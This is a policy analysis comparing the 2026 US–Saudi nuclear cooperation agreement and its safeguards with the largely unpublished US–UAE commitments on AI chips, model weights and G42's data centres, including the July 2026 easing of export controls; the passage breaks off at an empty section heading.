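Nephew (2026) explains in *Parsing Trump's Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia* that Washington could accept less than the gold standard because the standard was policy and never law. How much an administration adds to the legal minimum depends on how badly it wants the deal and who else is selling. According to Menton, Russia and China now dominate the reactor market. Volpe and Miller (2018) had already argued in *Geostrategic Nuclear Exports* that a gold-standard agreement with Saudi Arabia might not be the best way for the United States to compete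 with them.

A partner may also object on principle. Saudi Arabia has insisted on keeping its full right to enrich uranium under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*.

### What the Saudi agreement allows

In 2008 Saudi Arabia seemed to be following the UAE's path when it also signed a non-binding memorandum with the Bush administration, recording its intention to import fuel. The UAE turned its memorandum into a binding article within thirteen months, but Saudi Arabia never did. Over more than a decade of talks, it refused both to renounce enrichment and to accept the Additional Protocol. By 2023 its energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, was talking about developing the "entire nuclear fuel cycle" for both domestic use and export.

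The economics look doubtful because Saudi Arabia has no power reactors, and the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency found in a joint publication that its uranium deposits would be "severely uneconomic" to mine. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman suggested another possible motive in 2018, when he said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". The Arms Control Association often quotes this remark, but also notes that there is no evidence of Saudi Arabia breaking its treaty obligations.

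The Biden administration had already proposed allowing some Saudi enrichment as part of a bargain that also required Saudi Arabia to recognise Israel, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), but the October 2023 attack on Israel halted those talks. In November 2025 the Trump administration told Congress, as a 2020 law requires in such cases, that it would not require the Additional Protocol. Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the agreement on 20 July 2026, and Prince Abdulaziz signed on 22 July, the day the two governments announced it.

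On 23 July Trump wrote on social media that there would be "no enrichment of material" and that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. The text he later sent to Congress contains neither condition.

The US–Saudi agreement provides for a two-year Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study, starting as soon as the agreement takes effect. (Conversion turns processed uranium ore into the gas that centrifuges spin.) The study would consider which enrichment technologies could go to Saudi Arabia, whether the IAEA could safeguard them, and whether a plant would make commercial sense. The two governments could then agree in writing to let Saudi Arabia enrich American-linked uranium to 5 per cent. A second study, on the more highly enriched fuel that some newer reactor designs need, could raise the limit to 20 per cent. Enriching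 uranium to that level takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to less than 4 per cent.

None of this obliges the United States to supply anything. Menton adds that the agreement does not authorise the transfer of restricted data, which presumably includes enrichment technology, so any transfer would need further approval. For now, Saudi Arabia has won only a study, and the United States can veto its outcome. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, points out that Saudi Arabia also needs American consent to reprocess fuel covered by the agreement.

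But the veto covers only uranium that came from the United States or passed through American equipment. The agreement has no equivalent of the UAE's Article 7, so it would not clearly stop Saudi Arabia from enriching other uranium in a plant it built itself or bought elsewhere. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study came out against an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia would have to wait ten years before trying to build its own or buy one elsewhere, but the public text contains no such waiting period.

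It may be in one of two side letters, which Congress has received but which remain classified. One reportedly deals with the role of American suppliers. The letters could make the agreement considerably stricter than it looks, or looser. In the UAE's case, anyone could read the Agreed Minute and judge the restrictions.

The inspection terms are easier to judge because the administration sent Congress the full text of a separate bilateral safeguards agreement. The IAEA would carry out the inspections, and its Board of Governors would have to approve the agreement before any American–Saudi nuclear work could start. DW wrongly described the arrangement as leaving out the IAEA.

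The new agreement would add to the ordinary safeguards Saudi Arabia already accepts, but only at "covered sites", the places where the two countries cooperate. Saudi Arabia would have 180 days to give the IAEA a list of these sites, a description of each building and a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle work, and would update the information every year. Inspectors could visit a covered site at 24 hours' notice, or two if they were already there, and take environmental samples. Any enrichment, reprocessing or related research under the nuclear agreement would have to happen at a covered site.

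In the UAE, the Additional Protocol lets IAEA inspectors ask to see a workshop suspected of making centrifuge parts, even if the government has never declared it. If the IAEA received a tip that Saudi engineers were making such parts in a workshop outside Riyadh, routine inspections would not reach it because it would contain no uranium, and it would not be a covered site because no Americans worked there. The new Saudi agreement provides for consultations if a visit to a covered site leaves a question open, but apparently not for access anywhere else. The Arms Control Association concludes that the arrangement is better at catching the diversion of known material than at finding a secret programme, and the agreement's text seems to support that.

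### The black-box plant

If the study favours enrichment, the United States would reportedly build and run the plant. Saudi staff could not enter the part that held the centrifuges, which is why the arrangement is called a "black box". Saudi Arabia would get enriched uranium and the status of an enriching country without learning how to enrich. Similarly, a host state might use an AI model from an American-run data centre without getting the model's weights.

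FDD notes that the nuclear agreement contains no black-box terms, so the two governments would have to negotiate them separately. It is also unclear which American technology they would use. The United States has little civil enrichment capacity to spare, and US law will end imports of Russian reactor fuel after 2028. The country has never supplied enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons.

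Critics worry most about leaks. Saudi officials could pick up information during the joint study, before anyone had built a plant. Later, the Saudi nuclear regulator might need design details to license the plant, and the government would need some to declare it to the IAEA. The usual cautionary example is Abdul Qadeer Khan, whose network later passed through Dubai. According to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner (2026), Khan learned centrifuge technology and stole blueprints in the 1970s while working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a European enrichment consortium. But Khan was an insider, and a strict black box would exclude people in his position. The same piece calls a strict black box a real protection and criticizes the agreement for not requiring one.

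Saudi Arabia could also take over the plant. It nationalised the American-owned Arabian-American Oil Company in 1980, and a future government that had fallen out with Washington might do the same with a centrifuge hall. War might also force American staff to leave in a hurry, because an enrichment plant would be an obvious target. Houthi forces from Yemen have been attacking Saudi infrastructure, including the country's largest refinery, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026.

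If Saudi Arabia seized the enrichment plant, Washington would know almost at once. Saudi engineers who had never been inside would then have to work out how to run the centrifuges and how to rearrange them to produce weapons-grade uranium. A leak of centrifuge technology is more dangerous because it might go unnoticed. Saudi engineers who learned to make centrifuges could build them at another site, where the bilateral safeguards agreement would not apply. The plan is therefore most likely to fail where inspectors would have the least chance of seeing it. Requiring the Additional Protocol would not prevent a leak, but it would make a secret plant much harder to hide.

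### Is it a bad deal?

The administration's case is partly commercial. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises access for American companies, jobs, and "the highest standards" of safety and non-proliferation. Reuters' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) reports that the agreement calls for Westinghouse-designed AP1000 reactors in a project worth tens of billions of dollars. The agreement would also tie Saudi Arabia to American suppliers and American consent rights for 30 years.

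Supporters also say the deal shouldn't be judged against the gold standard, because hardly any country has ever met it. Menton, who has many criticisms of the deal, accepts this. If the United States had insisted on the standard, Saudi Arabia might have kept refusing and bought its reactors elsewhere. It had already sought bids for its first two reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. An American programme with some extra inspection may well be better than a Russian or Chinese one with none.

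That is a good argument for dropping the demand that Saudi Arabia permanently renounce enrichment, but it does not explain why the United States should offer to help with enrichment. Most of the 24 agreements that fall short of the standard simply lack a ban. Even South Korea's, which is unusually permissive, does not involve American centrifuges. Menton calls the enrichment offer "highly anomalous" and finds it gratuitous for a country whose nuclear programme has barely started.

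The threat of competition is also weaker for enrichment than for reactors. Russia and China already cooperate with Saudi Arabia on nuclear matters, but neither has supplied enrichment technology. Rosatom, the Russian state company, prefers to sell fuel for the lifetime of its reactors, so supplying enrichment technology would mean giving up business. Both countries also belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 exporting states as members. Since 2011, its guidelines have made the Additional Protocol a condition for exports of enrichment technology.

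The guidelines are not binding, and they allow other suitable safeguards "pending" the protocol. The administration might say that its bilateral agreement qualifies, but "pending" implies that the protocol is on its way, and Saudi Arabia has shown no sign of accepting it. The United States pushed for this condition. If it now makes an exception for Saudi Arabia, Russia and China will find it easier to make exceptions for their own friends.

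The reactor sales are also uncertain. Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "qualified suppliers", but these can include any company that both governments accept. According to the Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), reporting on one of the side letters suggests that Saudi Arabia may turn to non-American companies if they offer better terms. The Bush administration also promised reactor sales when it negotiated a nuclear agreement with India, but no American company has sold India a reactor since that agreement took effect in 2008.

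Trump has suggested that he wants Iran to stop enriching uranium for 15 to 20 years. Any serious settlement would also need the Additional Protocol, because strikes on Iranian plants have left the IAEA unsure what material survives. Iran has long refused restrictions that other countries escape, and it could easily reject these terms if Saudi Arabia could be enriching within a few years without the protocol.

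On balance, the critics have the stronger argument on inspection. The United States could have demanded the Additional Protocol and left enrichment open, as it did with South Korea. Saudi Arabia might have refused, as it had before, but the administration has not explained why an American reactor programme was worth giving up a condition that 144 states have accepted. Some experts, including Robert Einhorn in *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (Brookings, October 2026), would rather repair the deal than reject it.

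### Congress and the UAE's claim to equal terms

The letter sending the US–Saudi agreement to Congress is dated 24 August 2026, and the Congressional Record noted its arrival on 27 August. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) gives 24 July, apparently by mistake. The agreement needed no exemption from the statutory conditions, so it faces the same 90-day review as the UAE's.

Many members of Congress had wanted stricter terms. As a senator, Marco Rubio co-wrote a bill with the Democrat Edward Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept both the enrichment ban and the Additional Protocol. The bill did not pass, and Rubio, now Secretary of State, co-signed the memorandum recommending an agreement that included neither requirement. In November 2025 the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Jim Risch, and its senior Democrat, Jeanne Shaheen,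 said that any Saudi agreement should meet the gold standard. Even the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC objected, in *Congress Must Carefully Review U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* (2026), that the text fell short of what Trump had said was in it.

Opponents of the Saudi agreement have still not come close to blocking it. House Democrats had introduced a resolution of disapproval by 17 September, according to *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* (Zengerle 2026). Markey, who had tried to stop the UAE agreement in 2009, and Senator Jeff Merkley introduced one in the Senate on 15 October. By the end of November, Congress had held no public hearings on the Saudi agreement, whereas committees of both houses had held hearings on the UAE agreement.

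On 1 December Merkley and Markey said they expected a Senate vote late that week or early the next. As of 5 December no result had been reported. Reuters judged the resolution unlikely to pass both houses, which Republicans control until January, and Trump could veto it if it did. AGSI expects the agreement to take effect later in December.

The Democrats who take over Congress in January could still make the Saudi agreement harder to use. Congress once required certification that China was meeting certain non-proliferation conditions before nuclear exports could go there, and it could similarly require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol before receiving any exports. Trump could veto that too. Markey and Merkley have promised to keep trying.

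The Saudi agreement gives the UAE a much better claim under the equal-terms clause than the Iran deal did, because Saudi Arabia's terms are in an American nuclear cooperation agreement and are plainly looser. The Arms Control Association says that the UAE could renegotiate. *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026), a column in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, suggests that other countries with such agreements might also have the right to do so. That suggestion is doubtful, because the right comes from a clause in the UAE's own agreement and not from section 123.

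The Emirati government appears to have made no public statement about reopening its agreement. Ganapathy does not expect it to do so immediately, but thinks it would react if Saudi Arabia began moving towards enrichment, particularly since the rivalry between the two countries has sharpened. Waiting makes sense because, until the joint study ends, Saudi Arabia will have no enrichment plant and no permission to build an American one. The most the UAE could reasonably ask for before then is a study of its own and the possibility of American consent.

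Even that would require American consent to replace Article 7. The UAE would also want to know exactly what Saudi Arabia had received, but its right to request the details may not cover the two classified side letters.

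## 2024 to mid-2026: what the UAE and its companies promised about AI technology

For reactors, one published agreement sets out what the UAE may not do, who may inspect it and what the United States can do about a breach. The UAE and its leading AI company, G42, made their promises about AI in five separate instruments between April 2024 and May 2026. Only one of the five, the Pax Silica Declaration, has a fully public text, and it contains no obligations. The only one with known penalties is a contract between two companies.

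### An "intergovernmental" agreement between two companies

In April 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement governs the deal's security.

Despite its name, the agreement does not bind either state. Microsoft (2024) announced it as an agreement "between G42 and Microsoft", drawn up in close consultation with both governments. In November 2025 Microsoft called it a binding framework "between two private companies". According to Reuters' *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), each company must give security assurances to its home government, but at that point no direct agreement between the United States and the UAE covered the technology.

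Calling G42 "private" overstates its independence from the state, since Microsoft also calls it the UAE's "sovereign AI company". But a state does not become a party to a company's contracts by controlling the company. If Abu Dhabi told G42 to break the agreement, Microsoft would have a claim against G42, but the agreement would give the United States no claim against the UAE.

Microsoft and G42 have not released the text of their agreement. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a CSET study of the Gulf deals, reconstructed its terms from public statements and press reports. G42 must obey American export-control law, raise its security standards and guard against diversion of the technology to people Washington has not approved. It must also check who its customers are and stop Chinese firms from using Microsoft's technology to train AI models. A joint committee of the two companies is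 supposed to review all this every quarter. Neither Microsoft nor Chavez mentions any right for American officials to inspect.

If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties, enforce them through arbitration in London and seize G42's assets in many countries. In one respect this is tougher than the nuclear agreement, under which neither government can take the other to a tribunal unless both agree. But Washington would be relying on Microsoft to bring the case, and Microsoft owns part of G42, sits on its board and does business with it across the region.

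Nobody had settled the custody of model weights when the companies announced the deal. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that a second phase could include exporting weights, with no firm date. Weights could not be encrypted while a model was running, and Smith thought the promising technical solutions were at least a year away. One alternative was a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data centre that few people could enter. No US regulation at the time restricted exports of AI models. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have covered weights as well as chips, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, but the Trump administration abandoned it.

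The weights of some leading American models have probably reached the UAE anyway, in Microsoft's custody. Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that it was using its chips there to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. It had already installed the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older type of AI chip, and had licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. If the models were running on those chips, as Microsoft's statement implies, their weights were in Emirati data centres. It is unclear whether Smith's second phase referred to this arrangement or to giving the weights to G42 itself.

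The agreement also covers less than its name implies. Chavez finds that it and the related chip licence seem to apply only to the Azure systems that Microsoft runs inside G42's data centres. (Chavez dates the licence to September 2024; Nair (2024) relayed the first news of it that December in *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*.) Neither appears to cover G42's projects with other suppliers. G42 also removed equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and sold its stakes in Chinese technology firms, but it did both voluntarily and could presumably reverse them without breaching anything.

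Congress had 90 days to review the full text of the nuclear agreement. In May 2024 Michael McCaul, the Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing on the Microsoft deal. Microsoft has since said that it consulted members of both parties and changed the agreement to reflect their suggestions. Those changes may well have improved the agreement, but Microsoft could choose whose suggestions to accept.

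### The AI Acceleration Partnership and the campus

The two governments signed their own AI agreement a year later, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, as KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reported. They called it the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The official summary, the Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four paragraphs long and refers to "a set of joint commitments" without listing them.

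The summary is more specific about what each side wants. The United States will help with a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus that must meet "robust US security standards". A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The two governments will make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in America. They were to set up a working group within 30 days to carry out the plan and monitor progress. The summary has no terms on model weights, inspectors or breaches.

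Just Security suspected that the administration had not yet decided some of the crucial details, let alone disclosed them. Five months later, Chavez found that the detailed security conditions and how to enforce them were still unresolved. Without a text, an outsider cannot tell whether the partnership is a binding executive agreement or a joint statement that either government could drop at any time. The word "framework" suggests a joint statement.

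There is slightly more public information about who will run the campus. Its first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE. G42 (2025) says it is building this cluster for OpenAI, in partnership with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank. According to Chavez, G42 reportedly pays for and owns the site, and its subsidiary Khazna probably builds the data centres. OpenAI and other American companies will probably supply and operate the models and software.

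Under that plan, OpenAI or an American cloud company working for it would presumably hold the weights of OpenAI's models, on machines in a building owned by G42. This is an inference from how the plan divides the work, and Chavez found no equivalent of the Assurance Agreement to confirm it. Such an agreement could settle who may enter the machine halls, whether Emirati technicians may service the equipment, and who would erase the copies of the weights if OpenAI left. The Commerce Department and G42 did not name an operator for the other four gigawatts.

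Chavez cites reports of preliminary terms under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42's systems and the rest to American companies operating there. G42 would control the weights of any model it trained on its share. The published terms do not stop G42 from training a very large model, although its announcement describes a plan for "low-latency inferencing", which means running finished models quickly for nearby users.

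Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) suggested thresholds for the risk from chip sales in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, a Carnegie commentary from the week of the visit. They thought that tens of thousands of chips over two or three years would be a manageable risk, but that more than about 400,000 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent, over two years would put Gulf companies on track to build data centres as large as those that train the leading models. They count one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips as about 2.5 H100s. At that rate, G42's reported share of 100,000 chips a year would reach 500,000 H100-equivalents in two years, and probably more, because G42 is buying the later GB300. CNAS, which wants partners such as the UAE kept below the frontier, would presumably want a ceiling in the agreement, but the Commerce Department's summary does not include one.

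### Permission to buy 35,000 chips

After the May announcement, American rules still required government approval for every chip sale to the UAE. The licences came slowly, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The Saudi company Humain received a similar approval.

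G42's allowance of 35,000 chips is equivalent to roughly 90,000 H100s by the Carnegie conversion, well below the worrying level. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a full gigawatt takes about 500,000 such chips. The allowance would therefore use about 70 megawatts, around a third of the 200 megawatts the UAE planned to switch on first.

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said the approval came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. BIS was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so some details may have been unsettled at the time. BIS also promised to monitor compliance continuously. That puts an American agency with legal powers in charge of checking, which the Assurance Agreement does not do. There is no public information on what BIS may look at in Abu Dhabi or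 whether it can send its own people. Chavez, writing the month before, expected licences for the UAE to exclude Chinese technology and personnel and to require logs, audits and American inspection rights.

The Commerce Department did not mention weights or set out penalties. BIS could still suspend or revoke the permission, as it can any licence. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider the threat of refusing future licences to be America's strongest tool, because AI chips need replacing after three to five years. The threat only works on buyers that need licences, and in July 2026 BIS stopped requiring them for some Emirati buyers.

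Mohammed Soliman, who supported the sale and wrote the Middle East Institute's memo on it, called the security conditions a "vague mandate" and urged the Commerce Department to publish them so that chipmakers and data-centre companies could plan. The UAE's embassy quotes him on its website as an advocate of American data centres in the Gulf.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that want to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025. The UAE attended the launch and signed on 14 January 2026. By August there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

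NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints the Pax Silica declaration in full. The declaration consists mostly of things the signatories "affirm", "recognize" and "believe". They mention frontier AI models once, among the industries in which they encourage partnership. On security, they "understand the importance" of coordinating enforcement to protect sensitive technology from countries or entities of concern. A version on a Lithuanian government website, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, omits the reference to countries of concern. Neither version covers custody, inspection or breach, and Middle East Online's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* describes the declaration as non-binding.

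One line of the declaration may have some value for the UAE, because it says the signatories will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The United States used the same verb in its 2009 promise on reactor fuel, and the word commits a supplier to just as little in this declaration. After the UAE joined, American and Emirati officials were still discussing how to "operationalize" the declaration, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on the Eleventh U.S.-UAE Economic Policy Dialogue*.

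### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

The Regulated Technology Environment comes closest of the five to a working set of safeguards. It is a system of security controls for the data centres where G42 keeps advanced American chips, and no government signed it. G42 says it pioneered the system under the guidance of both governments, and that the system was approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines.

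G42 has published a description of its controls but not the rules. It says it restricts physical and electronic access to the chips, screens staff, logs activity continuously and separates the regulated systems from others. The company says it aligns the controls with the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53, the American government's catalogue of security controls for its own computer systems. This is a weaker claim than having passed an assessment, and G42 does not say which controls it has adopted. It also intends to add a system to track the chips and their use, which an American official has called voluntary.

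The UAE's ambassador in Washington made the most detailed promise about inspection. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) promised regular audits, third-party validation and "active oversight by both nations' governments". The promise covers all "approved UAE organizations" that acquire regulated American technology, so it should reach beyond G42. If it works as described, American officials could learn a good deal about what happens in these data centres. But the ambassador did not say who the auditors would be, whether they could arrive unannounced, or what would happen if they found something wrong.

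The system may also not cover model weights. G42's description covers chips and "regulated U.S. technologies", and weights would count as regulated technologies only if American rules or licence conditions regulated them. Locked halls and screened staff would in practice protect any weights stored on the chips, but would not determine who owns a copy or who must delete it.

The State Department has given some confirmation that the system exists. After American and Emirati officials met in a working group on 26 March 2026, the department acknowledged G42's progress on its "already operational" environment, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). It tied continued access to chips to "demonstrable security compliance" but did not explain what G42 would have to demonstrate.

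On 8 May 2026 the ambassador announced that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* reported this as the country's first such shipment. It was presumably only the first under the November authorisation, because Microsoft had been running advanced Nvidia chips in the UAE for some time. The ambassador did not say how many chips had arrived, but said that the campus's first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon".

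### A second "gold standard"

Al Otaiba signed the nuclear agreement and knows what "gold standard" means in Washington. In July 2025 he wrote that the partnership was setting a new "Gold Standard" for securing "AI models, chips, data and access" (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on America's AI Action Plan*). He repeated the line when the chip approval came through in November. In the May 2026 speech, he called the Regulated Technology Environment a gold standard that was "rigorous and transparent" (Al Otaiba, 2026, *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*). G42 uses the same term for it.

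The UAE also offers its nuclear record as a reason to trust it with AI. After the security promises in the May 2025 statement, the ambassador added "This is nothing new" and cited nuclear cooperation under "strict safeguards". The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* lists the 123 agreement under the heading "Track Record of Trust", on a page that also advertises a gold standard for AI.

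The nuclear record deserves some weight because the UAE has kept an important promise since 2009 and let international inspectors check. But that promise was binding, public and written by two governments, so the record is mostly evidence of how the UAE behaves under that kind of commitment. It is much weaker evidence of how G42 will behave under conditions that nobody outside the deal can read.

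In Article 7 of the 2009 agreement, the UAE gave up a nuclear capability of its own, which made the agreement unusual. The AI measures, as publicly described, protect American technology from third parties, above all China, without requiring the UAE to give up any AI capability. They most resemble the clauses on transfers and physical security that every 123 agreement must have, so in nuclear terms they would amount to an ordinary agreement at best.

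The UAE might fairly reply that nobody has asked it to give up anything similar. The US government wants the campus built, and a ban on training large models would make the chips less valuable to the UAE, which is paying for them.

### What the analysts find missing

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued in May 2025 that legal guarantees from the host government and robust verification should back up the security measures. They wanted regular reports on where the chips are, American approval before anyone re-exports them, and enough leverage to cut off supplies after a violation. Private licence conditions may require the reports and the approval. The guarantee from the Emirati state is most clearly missing from the public terms. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked for "verifiable guardrails" on the deals, according to The Cipher Brief.

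Chavez worries more about what happens after the chips arrive. A Gulf operator with 100,000 licensed chips could add a few thousand more, then extra power and another building. Each addition would look minor, but the site would end up far larger than anything American officials reviewed. Chavez found no central American body that monitors how exported AI technology is used, so Washington can only revoke licences after the harm has occurred. Even then, the host country's sovereignty over the buildings might outweigh an American company's contract. Gulf money also helps finance American AI companies, which could make them slow to complain about a partner.

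Chavez used only public sources, and the confidential terms may address some of these points. Keeping parts of them secret is reasonable, since publishing the floor plan of a facility that stores model weights would mostly help people trying to steal them. But the nuclear agreement shows that governments can publish who may inspect and what happens after a breach without revealing security arrangements. The table lists what is public about each instrument.

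| Instrument | Who made it | Text public? | Weight custody | Inspection | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance Agreement, April 2024 | Microsoft and G42 | No | Unsettled in 2024 | Joint company committee | Financial penalties, arbitration in London |
| AI Acceleration Partnership, May 2025 | US and UAE governments | Summary only | No public term | Working group monitors progress | No public term |
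| Chip authorisation, November 2025 | US Commerce Department, for G42 | Summary only | No public term | BIS monitors; powers on site unpublished | BIS can suspend or revoke |
| Pax Silica Declaration, signed January 2026 | UAE and other governments | Yes | None | None | None |
| Regulated Technology Environment, operational by March 2026 | G42, guided by both governments | Description only | Not mentioned | Audits and government oversight promised; details unpublished | No public term |

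## June to December 2026: from single licences to standing approval

Until 10 July 2026, G42 could buy only as many advanced chips as the Commerce Department had authorised. Since then, G42, the UAE government and eight American companies have been free to buy as many as they like without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), mentions no new Emirati promise about security, but it says the UAE reaffirmed its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres.

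### Out of two country groups and into a third

American export rules sort countries into lettered groups, which determine the licence exceptions exporters can use for each country. The UAE used to be in D:3, which covers countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, which covers those that raise concerns about missiles. The July rule, published in the Federal Register, moved it from both groups to A:5, a group for close partners.

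Much of the change is unrelated to AI. An American company can now use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile-technology controls at an Emirati arms fair. Members of A:5 also qualify for Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), an exception that covers some military goods, satellites and equipment for oil, desalination and nuclear power.

Since May 2025 BIS had enforced its licence requirement for the most advanced chips only in certain D groups and for companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Once the UAE left D:4, every Emirati buyer might have expected to escape the requirement, which would have gone much further than BIS wanted. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE by name and exempted only the buyers on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the regulations. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *US Extends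 EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, finds that the policy announcement and the legal text differ most on this point.

| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced chips | Other goods under STA | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence | No | 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes | None |
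| MGX, an Emirati AI investment company | Licence, with a favourable review | No | Not applicable |
| Everyone else | Licence | No | Not applicable |

A sale is exempt from the licence requirement only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. If G42 resold some of its chips to an unlisted Emirati bank, that transfer would need a licence even if the chips never left Abu Dhabi. State-owned companies do not count as government agencies. G42's entry names only one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology, so Khazna, which probably builds the data centres for the campus, would presumably need its own entry before it could receive or use chips.

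### Getting on the list, and off it

A company that wants to join the list writes to BIS. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to tell the company. For STA, BIS will weigh the applicant's record, its ability to comply with the rules, and American security and foreign policy, but the rule sets no criteria for chips. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* says nobody yet knows how the process will work in practice, and suggests from the favourable treatment of MGX that BIS may help other Emirati companies without listing them.

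The rule contains no procedure for removing a company from the list and does not specify what conduct would lead to removal. BIS can amend the list the same way it created it, without asking anyone. Its general power to suspend licence exceptions may be less useful for chips. Listed buyers receive chips "without a license or license exception" (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility*, 2026), so there would be no exception to suspend.

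G42 and Core42 do face a deadline, because BIS said in the introduction to the rule that they will have to apply for approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. BIS did not define the phrase. It could mean moving the headquarters, reincorporating in Delaware or selling a majority to American shareholders, and each would be a strange step for a company so close to the Emirati state. American courts could reach an American G42 more easily, but the change of nationality would not commit the Emirati state to anything.

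The conditions on chips are light for a buyer already on the list. The Edge Singapore reported that the rule does not cap the number of chips. It also does not specify who holds model weights or who may inspect a data centre. Part 744 of the regulations still restricts exports for dangerous uses and to suspect users, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to catch smuggling.

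The July rule may also have weakened the security and reporting conditions on G42's November 2025 authorisation, because licence conditions generally lapse once the goods stop needing a licence. Chips that G42 buys now come without a licence that could carry such conditions. The two governments may have preserved the old requirements in an unpublished document, and G42 may keep its Regulated Technology Environment running anyway, but neither protection would come from the rule.

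BIS expects the rule to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year across all types of goods and save $950 in paperwork. These savings are trivial for exporters, and American officials would have about 50 fewer chances a year to ask who will use the goods and how.

### The reasons, and Warren's objection

BIS gave several reasons for the upgrade. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and the UAE had supported Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. The UAE is the largest American trading partner in the Middle East and has more than $1 trillion invested in the United States. BIS also called it a regional leader in export control. Only the last reason concerns whether chips will be safe there. If true, it would be a big improvement on 2010, but BIS cited no findings from any audit or from G42's data centres.

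Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, suspected another reason, and called the arrangement a "corrupt deal" in the committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), issued the same day. She said the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, and that the President had made $263 million in connection with the purchase. She also cited reported concerns about technology leaking to China, and asked that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler testify.

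Warren's statement does not show that the investment led to the rule, and the defence relationship could plausibly explain it by itself. But the suspicion is hard to dispel because BIS put the July rule into force on the day the public first saw it, whereas Congress had months to examine the nuclear agreement before it took effect. Democrats take over Congress in January and could then hold the hearing Warren wanted.

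### Chinese customers in Emirati data centres

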